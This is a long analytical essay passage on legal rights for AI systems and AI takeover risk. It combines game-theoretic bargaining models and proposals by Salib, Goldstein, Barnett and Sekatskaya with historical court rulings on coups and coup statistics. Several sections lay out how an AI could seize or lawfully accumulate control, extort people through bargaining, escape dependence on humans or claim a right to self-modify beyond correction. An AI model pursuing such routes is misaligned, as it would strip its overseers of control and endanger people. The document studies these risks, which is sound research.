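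One of the paper's footnotes describes a less encouraging case. Portuguese inquisitors pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent because they could extort or confiscate the merchants' wealth, and they drove out nearly all of the country's commercial class. The inquisitors gained even though Portugal as a whole lost. A model that treats each side as a single player leaves out such cases.

### "Is Law Irrelevant?"

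These arguments assume that law affects what humans and the AI do. In a section called "Is Law Irrelevant?", Salib and Goldstein consider two reasons to doubt this: the realist view of international law, and Ellickson's finding that neighbours cooperate without much help from the law. Taken to the extreme, Ellickson's finding would mean that AIs will acquire contract and property rights whatever legislatures do, because recognising those rights is so beneficial.

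They reply to the realists that AI companies and the police, unlike states, don't operate in anarchy. If domestic law classes AIs as property, companies and police will mostly treat them that way. A company, for example, is unlikely to give an obsolete system its own bank account unless a statute requires it. Legislatures and courts change the law slowly, so better rules won't appear as soon as people need them.

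This answer is good but limited. It shows that law influences the people who deal with an AI, so an AI that wanted to predict those people would have to take the law into account, even if it didn't respect judges. The answer would no longer apply if nothing the police or the companies did could affect the AI.

Salib and Goldstein reply to Ellickson that strangers rely more on formal rules. Filan suggested in the interview that reputation might serve much of the same purpose. Going to court over a phone stolen from him in Britain would have cost more than the phone was worth, but companies often treat him well because he could complain about them in public. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but thought that much of its effect depends on law. At present, an AI's owner could lawfully empty its digital wallet, however good the AI's reputation.

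Salib and Goldstein then suppose that they are wrong and that changing the law cannot change anyone's payoffs. If so, the gains from repeated trade already exist, and the two sides are playing a stag hunt, a coordination game named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so it needs a way to find out what the other side will do.

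Suppose that lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that people will trade. Trading is worth 6,000*p* to the AI and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so the AI trades only if *p* is above 50%. That threshold falls to 20% if trade is worth 9,000 and rises to about 91% if trade is worth 5,100. A statute that raised the AI's estimate from 40% to 60% would prevent a war if trade were worth 6,000. It would make no difference at 9,000, because the AI would have traded anyway, or at 5,100, because 60% would still be too low.

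Granting an AI rights while people can still dominate it is a credible signal, because people give up the option of keeping everything it produces. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights as soon as AIs can use them sensibly, but accept that these rights would do little good once people had nothing left to trade.

### What the two sides could bargain over

Salib and Goldstein use an example to show why two enemies might prefer a deal to a war. A war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects to get 40% by fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both, and such a division is possible because a deal saves the 20% that war would destroy.

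If the AI wins with probability *p* and war destroys a share *d*, the AI expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and people expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so the amount left to bargain over is *d*, whatever the value of *p*. The first row below is Salib and Goldstein's example, and the others vary its numbers.

| AI's chance of winning | War destroys | AI expects | People expect | Left to bargain over | People's share in a deal |
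|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | 4% | 20% | 4% to 24% |
| 95% | 1% | 94.05% | 4.95% | 1% | 4.95% to 5.95% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% to 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the AI's odds of winning a conflict rise from 50% to 95%, the room for a deal stays the same size, but the shares people could get within it are much smaller. They would now accept a little over 4%, and the AI would never give them more than 24%. The size of that room depends on how much the conflict would destroy, and when the destruction falls to 1%, almost none is left.

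The AI in the fourth row has decisive practical control, since it is certain to win. It would still gain from a settlement, because a war would destroy a fifth of what it wanted. Being unbeatable therefore does not by itself make an AI indifferent to agreements with people. The room for a deal disappears only in the last row, where the AI is certain to win and a war would destroy nothing it wanted.

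This is why Salib and Goldstein recommend ensuring that an AI would still have much to lose from conflict with people. An off switch that worked only some of the time would help. So would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose, since people could manage without those chips better than an AI could. These measures rely on force rather than law, although law could help maintain the resulting bargain.

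Such a bargain might not hold for long, because it rests only on the damage a war would do. If people accept 15% today and war becomes less damaging next year, the AI could demand new terms. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore also requires people to have something to sell.

### Who would still need people

Salib and Goldstein sort AIs into three classes. People can reliably control a low-power AI, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A moderate-power AI has roughly human abilities, though they may be well above or below human level. People cannot easily control it, but it would suffer losses in a conflict. A high-power AI could defeat humanity with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trade.

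They define the middle class broadly. Even an AI that did every useful job better than any person might belong in it, because of comparative advantage. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

An AI can copy itself, so it might be short of chips rather than time. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many, so it always has a use for one more chip. If steering a repair robot takes chip time away from the search, the AI may prefer to hire people to look after its servers and pay them in something it can easily produce, such as vaccine designs.

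Whether a powerful AI hires humans depends on which resources it is short of. Suppose a repair takes a robot ten hours of chip time and 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A human technician uses no chip time, but her food, heating and transport take 20 kilowatt-hours. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the AI hires her and saves ten hours of chip time. If energy is scarce, it uses the robot and saves 15 kilowatt-hours. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people starve. A sufficiently capable AI might instead relieve the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips again. They consider this plausible but do not claim to know it.

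Land could cause the same trouble as energy, since fields and solar farms compete for it. Comparative advantage explains why an AI would want a technician to repair a server, but not why it would pay her rather than force her to do it. An AI that could easily win a war might also find it easy to run a labour camp, where contract law would not protect the inmates. Legal recognition therefore matters only if people can refuse to work and the AI would rather avoid the consequences of their refusal.

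Salib and Goldstein concede that granting or withholding rights makes no difference against a high-power AI: "We are dead either way." Here they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, but the two pairs disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as high-power, and so about how long law can make a difference.

### When rights would increase the danger

Rights could also help an AI to reach the high-power class. Salib and Goldstein say that granting them would increase the risk if three conditions held together:

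1. The AI has moderate power when it receives the rights.
2. It can use them to increase its power substantially.
3. Its power grows so much that it becomes a high-power AI, with nothing to fear from a conflict and nothing to gain from trade.

In that case, people would have traded an early war they might have won for a later one they could not win. The first two conditions are not very restrictive, because the rights are supposed to matter only for moderately powerful AIs, and an AI with money can buy chips. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third condition.

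Salib and Goldstein think the exchange is usually worth making, because in their model war is practically certain without rights. Suppose people would win an early war half the time and always lose a late one, and that with rights, peace holds unless the AI crosses into the high-power class. Rights then improve people's chances of avoiding defeat as long as the AI is less than 50% likely to cross. But if war without rights were only 50% likely, people would avoid defeat 75% of the time anyway, and rights would help only if the chance of crossing were below 25%. The case for rights is therefore much weaker for anyone who doubts that current law makes war nearly inevitable.

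One proposal attaches duties to an AI's legal rights to make it less likely that the AI gains decisive control. An AI might not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. Because many violations would do no immediate harm, courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI pursue power. Fines could deter an AI that owned property, since it would have something to lose, but only while someone could still collect them. The duties therefore have to keep an AI from becoming strong enough to defy them.

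The moderate-power period might also be short. Salib and Goldstein expect moderately powerful systems to predominate in the short and medium term, and point out that comparative advantage doesn't end at a fixed time. But if both sides expected the period to end within a few months, the AI would have little future trade to protect. People would also have a reason to attack while they still could, as states sometimes attack a rising rival. Salib and Goldstein think that gains from trade prevent this kind of conflict, but that is true only if the gains arrive before the balance of power changes.

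### Taking over without breaking the law

An AI with property rights might never need to attack. Suppose that AIs start with 1% of the world's wealth and increase it by 20% a year, while everybody else's wealth grows by 2%. After 29 years, the AIs own more than half of all wealth without having broken any law, and people are about 78% richer. Some would consider this a good outcome and others a slow takeover.

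The AI researcher Matthew Barnett defends legal freedoms for AIs in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He considers an AI with roughly human abilities whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Stealing or cheating would put it at risk of deactivation, which would mean fewer paperclips. If it could own property, it could openly buy or make paperclips and would have little reason to deceive anyone.

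One critic compared giving AIs property rights to giving burglars our money so that they don't break into our houses. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it may own property, but it might get even more if it also secretly starts a pandemic. Whatever the law allows, an AI that doesn't care about the law will look for profitable ways to break it.

Barnett answered with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties go to war because they fail to reach a bargain, not just because they want different things. The critic replied that the bargain might amount to extortion. AIs could agree to take what people own, then offer to accept it without a fight. As the AIs stood to lose less from war, the terms would get worse, until the best offer left to people was a painless death. In the bargaining table, the largest share that people can hope for also falls towards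 nothing as the AI's odds of winning approach 100% and the destruction from war approaches zero.

Barnett replied that in the short run, people would still have practical control over most of the physical world and could punish an AI that harmed them. In the long run, he argued, people would be easier to harm, but an AI would have less reason to harm them because they would no longer stand in its way. He noted that hunter-gatherers today almost never obstruct anyone's plans.

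The example of hunter-gatherers is less reassuring than it sounds, because they lost most of their land to people who wanted it for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares note that until fairly recently, people did not respect the property of humans from other cultures. Barnett anticipated a version of this objection, that people clear forests without meaning to harm the animals in them. He replied that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up. AIs might also adopt a rule against harming weaker agents, because each of them could one day be weaker than its successors.

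The critic thought this relied too much on human psychology. Most police officers and judges are honest partly because most people care what those they respect think of them. A society whose members all broke rules whenever it benefited them would struggle to find anyone to enforce those rules. This seems the more serious problem, because Salib and Goldstein also rely on enforcers who follow the law by default.

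Legal recognition as an owner matters most when an AI accumulates resources lawfully. An AI that cannot own anything must steal or act through a human front, and either can fail. If it could hold legal title, banks and courts would help it gather resources and protect it from anyone who tried to take them back. Practical control could then pass to the AI even if the law worked perfectly throughout. People might be able to reverse the process by repealing the AI's property rights, depending on how much it already controlled when they tried.

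### Would an AI value the law for its own sake?

In all these arguments, an AI obeys the law only while it benefits from doing so. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that an AI able to rewrite itself might instead choose to keep values that were friendly to people, even after it had become strong enough to discard them. She compares the AI to a person offered a pill that would stop them from caring about babies. Most people would refuse the pill, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because they care about babies now.

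Her argument is about moral values, but it could also apply to legal order. An AI that valued keeping its agreements might keep them even once it could safely break them. Law could then still restrain the AI after human cooperation was no longer necessary.

Sekatskaya sets demanding conditions. The values must really be part of the AI's character, and she thinks current training methods, which she regards as coercive, teach systems to fake them. People would also have to recognise AIs as legal persons, with a right to modify themselves and a right against interference by others. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, think a right to self-improvement would make people less safe, because it could quickly upset the balance on which cooperation depends. A government could not follow both recommendations. Sekatskaya's proposal would also leave people without the means to correct the AI's values if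 they turned out to be fake.

An AI that valued legal order might also decide for itself whom that order protected. Sekatskaya suggests that any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. Two AIs could strictly follow that rule and respect each other's property without counting people as members of their group.

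## Court decisions about rulers who took power unlawfully

Judges have often had to decide whether a general or a prime minister who seized power governs a country, though no court has yet had to decide this about an AI. The question usually arises when the new ruler has detained someone under a decree, and the prisoner's lawyer argues that the decree is void because the ruler had no authority to issue it. The judges must then decide who the lawful government is.

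Mahmud collected the known cases of this kind, up to the early 1990s, from eleven former colonies with English-style common law. His survey leaves out coups that nobody challenged in court, and rulers who expected to lose had a strong reason to keep the question away from judges. In the cases he collected, the courts validated every usurper who was still in power, with one exception.

### Judges who validated the new ruler

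President Iskander Mirza of Pakistan annulled the country's constitution on 7 October 1958, dismissed the government and put the head of the army in charge of martial law. An election was due in February, and Mahmud thinks Mirza's real purpose was to stop it. Twenty days later, in *State v. Dosso*, the Supreme Court held that the coup was lawful because it had succeeded. The judges turned Kelsen's account of revolutions into a rule for deciding cases, under which whoever could make the inhabitants conform had created a new legal order.

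The judges cited no evidence that anyone was conforming. They also held that the fundamental rights in the old constitution had disappeared with it, so defendants who had relied on those rights in the lower courts lost. The next day, the head of the army removed Mirza, ending the government that the court had found effective. Fourteen years later, the Chief Justice's successors pointed out that he had helped to draft the martial-law order he was ruling on.

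In Uganda, Prime Minister Milton Obote faced demands in February 1966 for an investigation into corruption. He suspended the National Assembly, scrapped the constitution and had a hastily reconvened assembly approve a new one in April. Michael Matovu, a county chief whom the government had detained, argued that the old constitution still protected him. Obote's lawyers told the High Court that it had no power to rule on a constitution's validity. The judges held that they did have that power, but they found the reasoning in *Dosso* "irresistible and unassailable" and ruled that the new constitution was valid.

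The Ugandan judges did at least look at evidence, though it came from unchallenged affidavits by Obote's own officials. They also noted that every foreign country Uganda dealt with had recognised the new government. Peftinas points out that the judges could have dismissed the case for procedural errors but chose to overlook them. They never explained whether popular "acceptance" meant approval or just a lack of resistance, which became the main issue in later cases.

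The High Court of South Africa still applied the same reasoning in 1994, in *Mangope v. Van Der Walt and Another*. Bophuthatswana was one of the territories South Africa had declared independent under apartheid. Its government lost control of strikes and looting that March, and South African troops came in at its request. South Africa's foreign minister then told Bophuthatswana's president, Lucas Mangope, that he could no longer continue as head of government. Mangope sued, and the judge ruled against him five weeks after the takeover. The judge found that the two administrators South Africa had appointed were firmly in control and most people were complying, so theirs was the lawful government. He considered requiring popular support as well, but thought it would be difficult to test. He added that annulling the takeover would do little to help the community in practice if the new rulers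 were in fact fully in control.

### Rhodesia's two sets of judges

On 11 November 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Britain called the declaration illegal, and within a week its Parliament had taken back the colony's power to make laws. The governor dismissed the prime minister, Ian Smith, and his cabinet, but they ignored him, and the army and civil service kept working for them. Both Britain and Smith asked the judges to stay in office, so for more than two years it was unclear which constitution the judges were sitting under.

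Stella Madzimbamuto challenged the detention of her husband Daniel, a political activist, in court. In 1966 two judges held that Smith's government was unlawful but upheld its emergency measures, because otherwise the country would have no working law. One of them thought it "completely unrealistic" to assume that a court decision could alter the situation. On appeal in January 1968, five judges split three ways. Two thought Smith's government was lawful inside the country, while two thought it was merely in control but could do anything the old government could have done. The fifth thought it was neither, but would uphold measures needed for public order. The court found the particular detentions invalid on a narrower ground, and the government issued new detention orders.

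The case then went to the Privy Council, the court in London that heard final appeals from British colonies. Lord Reid held that a usurper cannot be the lawful ruler while the ousted government is still trying to regain control, because otherwise the ousted government would be opposing the lawful ruler by trying to return. Britain was still trying to regain control, so Smith's laws had no legal force, even if they were necessary.

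Smith and his justice minister had already sworn affidavits that they would not enforce such a ruling and would forbid officials to help anybody appeal. The Rhodesian judge Fieldsend resigned in March 1968 over the loss of the right to appeal, and another judge resigned in August. Later that year, in *R v. Ndhlovu*, the remaining appeal judges declared that the Privy Council's decision did not bind them. The Chief Justice now predicted that British sanctions would fail to bring Smith down, and concluded that Smith's constitution was the only valid one.

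The Privy Council's judgment had almost no effect inside Rhodesia because Daniel Madzimbamuto's jailers took their orders from Smith. The judge in the data-centre example would be in the same position if the bank, the police and the technicians had all announced in advance that they would ignore her.

The Privy Council and the Rhodesian court disagreed less about the law than it seems. The Privy Council accepted the outcomes in *Dosso* and *Matovu*, and treated Rhodesia differently only because the contest there was not over. Peftinas notes that this left the Rhodesian judges free to say, a few months later, that the contest had ended. Both courts would recognise a usurper who had definitely won, but they made different forecasts about whether Smith had.

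### Judges who refused

In the *Lakanmi* case, decided on 24 April 1970, Nigeria's Supreme Court ruled against a military government that was still in power. The soldiers who took over in 1966 had issued decrees that confiscated the property of named people and barred the courts from reviewing the confiscations. The judges struck these decrees down, reasoning that civilian ministers had invited the army to form an interim government, so the constitution still limited what that government could do.

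Fifteen days later the government issued another decree, describing the events of 1966 as revolutions that had abolished the old legal order. In it, the government claimed absolute power to make laws and cancelled any judgment to the contrary. The Supreme Court gave in. The judges had also chosen a bad issue to resist on, because the confiscations were aimed at corrupt officials and many Nigerians supported them.

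Pakistan's Supreme Court repudiated *Dosso* in April 1972, in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab*. The judges held that General Yahya Khan, who had seized power in 1969, had been a usurper throughout. They argued that Kelsen had described how legal orders work and had never meant to give courts a rule for rewarding whoever seized power. They thought a new order needed its citizens' habitual obedience, which a successful coup did not prove. One judge conceded that a usurper might silence the courts by force for a time, but thought he should be tried for treason at the first opportunity after he lost power.

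Yahya Khan had already lost power when the court ruled, having handed it over in December 1971 after a civil war that broke up the country. The judges had nothing to fear from him, but they still could not undo everything he had done, because the elected government then in office owed its position to an election held under his rules. They therefore upheld various acts of his regime, including any that promoted "the good of the people". Mahmud thinks this phrase gave later usurpers a way to justify their actions. When General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew the government in 1977, the same court excused his coup as a temporary departure from the constitution, but he stayed in power until he died in 1988.

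Pakistan's record is strong evidence for the view that courts accept whoever holds power. Its Supreme Court upheld a ruler who was in office, condemned one who had left it, and then let the next, Zia, stay. In *Asma Jilani*, the court had clearly and publicly threatened usurpers with trial for treason, but this did not deter Zia.

### Fiji: a government that went to court and lost

As the American lawyer Edelstein writes in *The Prasad Affidavits*, every judgment against a revolutionary government before the one in Fiji came either after the government had fallen or from a foreign court that the government ignored.

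On 19 May 2000 George Speight and armed supporters stormed Fiji's parliament and took the prime minister, Mahendra Chaudhry, and his cabinet hostage. Speight's group claimed that the 1997 Constitution did not protect indigenous Fijians from a government whose leader was of Indian descent. Ten days later the police commissioner told the president that his force could no longer guarantee the nation's security. That evening, on board a naval vessel, the head of the armed forces, Commodore Frank Bainimarama, told the president that the constitution offered no way out of the crisis and should be abolished. Bainimarama then took power and abolished it by decree.

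In July he handed over to an interim civilian government under Laisenia Qarase. Speight's group released the last hostages on 14 July in return for a promise of immunity, which the army later withdrew because some of the group had kept weapons. The elected ministers were now free, but the interim government stayed in office and set up a body to collect proposals for a new constitution.

Chandrika Prasad, a farmer who had lost his property in the unrest, asked the High Court to declare that the 1997 Constitution was still in force. The government's lawyers argued only that he had no right to bring the case. They did not file evidence on the main question, although the judge told them to. In November Justice Anthony Gates ruled for Prasad. The government appealed two days later and asked to submit new evidence.

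The government could have ignored Gates's ruling or replaced the judges. It kept them in office by decree, and it provided security and administrative help when the five appeal judges came to hear the case. All five had sworn their oaths under Fiji's earlier constitutions, and none under the new decrees. In *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), the Court of Appeal of Fiji remarked that it knew of no other case in which the rulers themselves had asked a court to endorse them. The government evidently thought a favourable judgment was worth some risk.

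The judges first considered necessity, a doctrine that excuses unlawful acts in an emergency. They accepted that it would have covered martial law until the hostages were free and order had returned. But it could not cover the permanent abolition of a constitution, which Bainimarama had intended. The government could therefore win only by showing that it had replaced the old legal order with a new one.

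The judges required two things for this. The government had to be firmly in control, with no rival, and the population had to acquiesce, which meant accepting the new order and not just submitting out of fear. The government had to prove both to a high standard. The judges would look at the situation on the day of the hearing, not at the time Bainimarama took over.

| What the government had to prove | What it could show | How the judges answered |
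|---|---|---|
| Firm control and no rival government | The army had restored order and put down a mutiny in November, and nobody was resisting by force | A rival need not be armed. Chaudhry's coalition claimed at least 44 of the 71 seats in the lower house, was suing, and was ready to return |
| People were obeying it | Government departments were working normally | Tax and land officials were doing their usual jobs under mostly unchanged laws, which proved little |
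| They obeyed because they accepted it | Bainimarama swore that most people did | A bare statement of belief was not proof, and five volumes of affidavits contradicted it |
| Enough time had passed to show acceptance | About seven months | Passive compliance over so short a period was not persuasive when the government restricted protest and nobody had voted for it |

The affidavits came from trade unions, religious organisations, lawyers and women's groups, among others. Several described how the government had used its emergency powers. A minister revoked the permit for a peace rally less than 48 hours before it was due to start. Civil servants were not allowed to wear blue, the colour of a campaign for a return to parliamentary democracy. Police held and questioned one man for two and a half hours because he had asked people to stay at home on 19 February, the day the appeal hearing began.

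These measures may have kept people quiet, but they also made it almost impossible for the government to prove that people had consented. In the game, threats worked as well as persuasion on the hundred officials, but under the Fijian test only willing cooperation helps a ruler in court.

On 1 March 2001 the judges held that the government had failed to prove acquiescence, that the 1997 Constitution was still the supreme law, and that Parliament had never been dissolved. To avoid chaos, they also ruled that acts needed for the ordinary running of the state could still be valid if those acts did not infringe constitutional rights or help the usurpation.

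### What the government did next

The government's lawyer had told the court that, if the government lost, it would do its best to promote a return to constitutional government. Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Great Council of Chiefs, which appointed the president under the 1997 Constitution, said it accepted the decision. Fiji held a general election under that constitution between 25 August and 1 September. Edelstein describes the judgment as the first court order to overthrow a government.

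The judgment restored a constitution and led to an election, but it did not restore the people whom Speight had driven out, which probably made it easier to obey. Most of the same people stayed in office. The chiefs reappointed the interim president, and Qarase led the caretaker government and then won the election. Chaudhry never got his job back. According to The Fiji Times' *Courts walk a tightrope when judging coups, says Fraenkel*, the political scientist Jon Fraenkel thinks his return was inconceivable after the events of 2000. Chaudhry's party was divided, and he advised dissolving parliament.

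Fraenkel also doubts that anyone, judges included, can reliably tell real support from fearful submission. Edelstein likes the test better than the way the judges applied it. They decided the case on written statements, and he would have preferred a public trial with cross-examination, partly because making a government defend itself in public could affect whether people accept it. Both criticisms matter, but putting the burden of proof on the ruler makes them less serious, because the old constitution then survives when the evidence is unclear.

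The constitution survived for eight years. On 5 December 2006 Bainimarama overthrew Qarase. This time he left the constitution formally in place, and the president appointed him prime minister. Qarase sued, and in October 2008 the High Court upheld the new government, ruling that the president had reserve powers to appoint it. One of the judges was Gates, who had ruled for Prasad in 2000 and was now acting chief justice.

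The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 9 April 2009 and held that Bainimarama's government was unlawful. The next day the president announced that he had abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge. He reappointed Bainimarama as prime minister the day after that. Gates soon returned as chief justice. The Pacific Islands Forum and the Commonwealth suspended Fiji later that year after Bainimarama put off elections.

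In 2001 and again in 2009, Fiji's Court of Appeal ruled that an army-backed government was unlawful. The 2001 government complied, but the 2009 government got rid of the court. Legal doctrine doesn't explain the difference. Qarase, who led the first government, could comply and still win an election, whereas Bainimarama, who led the second, would have had to hand power to somebody else. Still, Bainimarama had spent more than two years trying to govern under the old constitution and defending himself in court, and he stopped only when he lost.

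Bainimarama's government issued a new constitution by decree in 2013. Amending it required the support of 75 per cent of all registered voters in a referendum, which made amendment almost impossible. Bainimarama lost power after the 2022 election, and in 2025 the Supreme Court had to decide the constitution's legal status. Rejecting it would have undermined the judges' own authority, since they held office under it, but accepting it in full would have meant enforcing rules that nobody had agreed to. The court recognised the constitution but not its amendment rules. Bainimarama therefore obtained lasting recognition for most of it, but lost the rules meant to stop his successors from changing it.

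### Money in other countries

A ruler who can dismiss every judge at home has no such power over judges abroad. Venezuela keeps about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president, although Nicolás Maduro still controlled the army and the ministries. Each man appointed his own board to run Venezuela's central bank, and both boards claimed the right to give instructions about the gold. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British judges must accept the British government's statement of whom it recognises as a foreign head of state. The ruling gave Guaidó's appointees the stronger claim in London, even though he controlled very little in Venezuela.

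US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. By August her government was seeking the gold's return, as Euronews reported in *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York* cited a Financial Times report that a deal to move the gold was close, and that the gold could then support government borrowing.

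The dispute over the gold continued after the deal. In October the government and the National Assembly elected in 2015, which the opposition had controlled, named a six-member panel to press Britain for the gold, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Forms Gold Panel of 6 for London* (2026). On 28 October Rodríguez publicly demanded it back and called its retention theft, the Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026) reported. She also told her foreign ministry and attorney general to pursue the claim, according to Martinez's *Venezuela Orders Action to Win Back Gold* (2026). A British ruling that recognised the opposition's authority over the assets was still an obstacle, as Perfil noted in *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución inmediata de sus reservas* (2026). A month later, Cedar News' *Venezuela's 31 tonnes of gold are worth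 over $4 billion* (2026) reported that the Bank of England could not release any of the gold without a court order.

The gold has been frozen for more than six years, and Caracas has been unable to use it. Martinez, in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (2026), put it at roughly $4 billion, about twice the value a British court gave it in 2022. To get the gold back, the government has had to work with the opposition's assembly, which it had long since pushed aside at home.

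Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The United States did not recognise the Taliban as the country's government. In February 2022 President Biden froze the money and set half of it aside to benefit the Afghan people, and that half later went to a foundation in Switzerland. Families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 had won judgments against the Taliban and asked for the other half.

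In February 2023, a federal judge in New York refused to give the Afghan central bank's money to the Taliban's creditors, and an appeals court upheld the decision in August 2025. The trial judge reasoned partly that he could treat the money as the Taliban's only if he found that they were Afghanistan's government, which only the president could decide. The lack of recognition thus kept the money from both the Taliban and their creditors. Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025, but that did not give the Taliban access to the money in New York.

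These two disputes are better evidence that recognition matters than anything in Pakistan or Rhodesia, but they do not show law overriding practical control. The Bank of England had practical control of the gold and the Federal Reserve of the dollars, and legal recognition determined whose instructions they would follow. The judges were largely following their own governments' foreign policy, so a change in that policy could release the assets without any change in who rules Venezuela or Afghanistan.

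### What the rulers still needed

Even rulers who could ignore judges usually tried to win them over first. Obote's officials swore affidavits, Smith's government argued its case in two Rhodesian courts, and Bainimarama fought Qarase's lawsuit in two courts before the president dismissed the judges. None of these rulers could have run a country without clerks, police officers and foreign banks. A favourable judgment gave them reason to believe they could deal with the new government without getting into trouble later.

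Judges can withhold that reassurance, but doing so often weakens the courts. The Court of Appeal of Fiji observed that governments whose coups were held invalid had often responded by cutting the courts' powers, and that judges who resigned on principle made room for the usurper's friends. Mahmud recommends that judges decline to answer the question, on the ground that it is political. This would deny the ruler an endorsement and give him less reason to attack the court. As in the game with a hundred officials, a court's silence also hurts the person claiming power. But it leaves the prisoner who brought the case in his cell.

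If an AI took over a country's ministries, whether its rule was lawful would depend on which precedent the judges followed. Five weeks of firm control and general compliance might be enough under *Mangope*. Under *Prasad*, the AI would have to prove that people accepted its rule, and smoothly running tax offices would count for almost nothing. An elected parliament willing to return would also count as a rival government, even if it could not fight.

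What an AI would lose by failing the test would depend on whom it still needed. Smith could disregard the Privy Council because Rhodesian gaolers obeyed him, and he would have been in serious trouble if they had stopped. An AI that ran its prisons without human gaolers would not have that weakness. The foreign cases depend on assets being held in a country the ruler does not control. An AI with decisive practical control of one country could still have its money frozen in another, but if it also controlled London and New York, banks there could not withhold its money.

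## The historical record of coups, resistance and conquest

Most judges in the coup cases ruled months or years after the takeover, when officials had already decided whom to obey. A legal signal should have its greatest effect earlier, in the hours when nobody knows who will win. Most of the evidence about those hours comes from military coups.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the sitting leader. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists containing 2,141 possible events, then removed plots, rumours, riots, foreign invasions and anything they could not verify. This left 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227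 (49.7%) succeeded.

The proportion of attempts that succeed has barely changed since. *Coups and Regimes* counts 491 attempts in a later version of the data, 245 of them successful. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) put the total at more than 490. Powell and Thyne then provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), soldiers there fought forces loyal to the military government for several hours before the defence ministry claimed to have regained control. Powell and Thyne have also announced substantial revisions, so the exact total is not settled.

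The estimate that half of coup attempts succeed depends somewhat on definitions. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compared six datasets, in which between 40% and 51% of attempts succeeded. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which also counts conspiracies, listed 1,161 events as of February 2026.

Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the constitution denies him, and removed 52 of them from their list. These cases matter a great deal here because the leader starts with a valid legal title and uses it to escape the limits on his office. South Korea's president attempted a self-coup in 2024.

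### Making a fact

The political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he argues that a coup is a coordination game among officers, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of election that the more popular side wins. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and to avoid getting their soldiers killed fighting their own army.

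Plotters therefore try to make everyone believe that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact". They seize the main radio or television station and announce that the whole army is with them and that any resistance is minor. If enough commanders believe the announcement, they join the coup or stay in barracks, and the announcement becomes true.

It matters that a coup announcement, like a court's judgment, is public and that everyone hears it at once. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) quotes a Foreign Policy interview in which Singh explains that an officer who sees a tweet doesn't know how many other officers have seen it.

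Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, model coups in which each potential participant has only a private estimate of the regime's strength, slightly different from everyone else's. Suppose that backing a winning coup has a payoff of 1 and backing a losing one a payoff of −3, as in the game with a hundred officials, and that the private estimates are almost exact. To an officer at the tipping point, any share of the others joining, from none to all, then seems equally likely. The chance that at least a quarter will join is 75%, which is just enough to make joining worthwhile. The coup therefore succeeds only if it needs a quarter of the officers or fewer. This private uncertainty helps the incumbent, and plotters who need most of the army must find a way to address all of it at once. However, laboratory experiments have given this kind of solution only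 limited support.

Singh found that coup attempts by generals succeed more often than those by the majors and colonels who command fighting units, and that attempts by junior officers and enlisted men succeed least often. Generals can make a coup look finished before it starts, because other officers assume that a general has already talked to his colleagues. Albrecht and colleagues found an even larger gap when they sorted plotters by political position. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and all other officers in 29%. Gamal Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian colonel, appears in both groups. He was an outsider when he helped overthrow the king in 1952, and a member of the ruling junta when he pushed out General Naguib in 1954.

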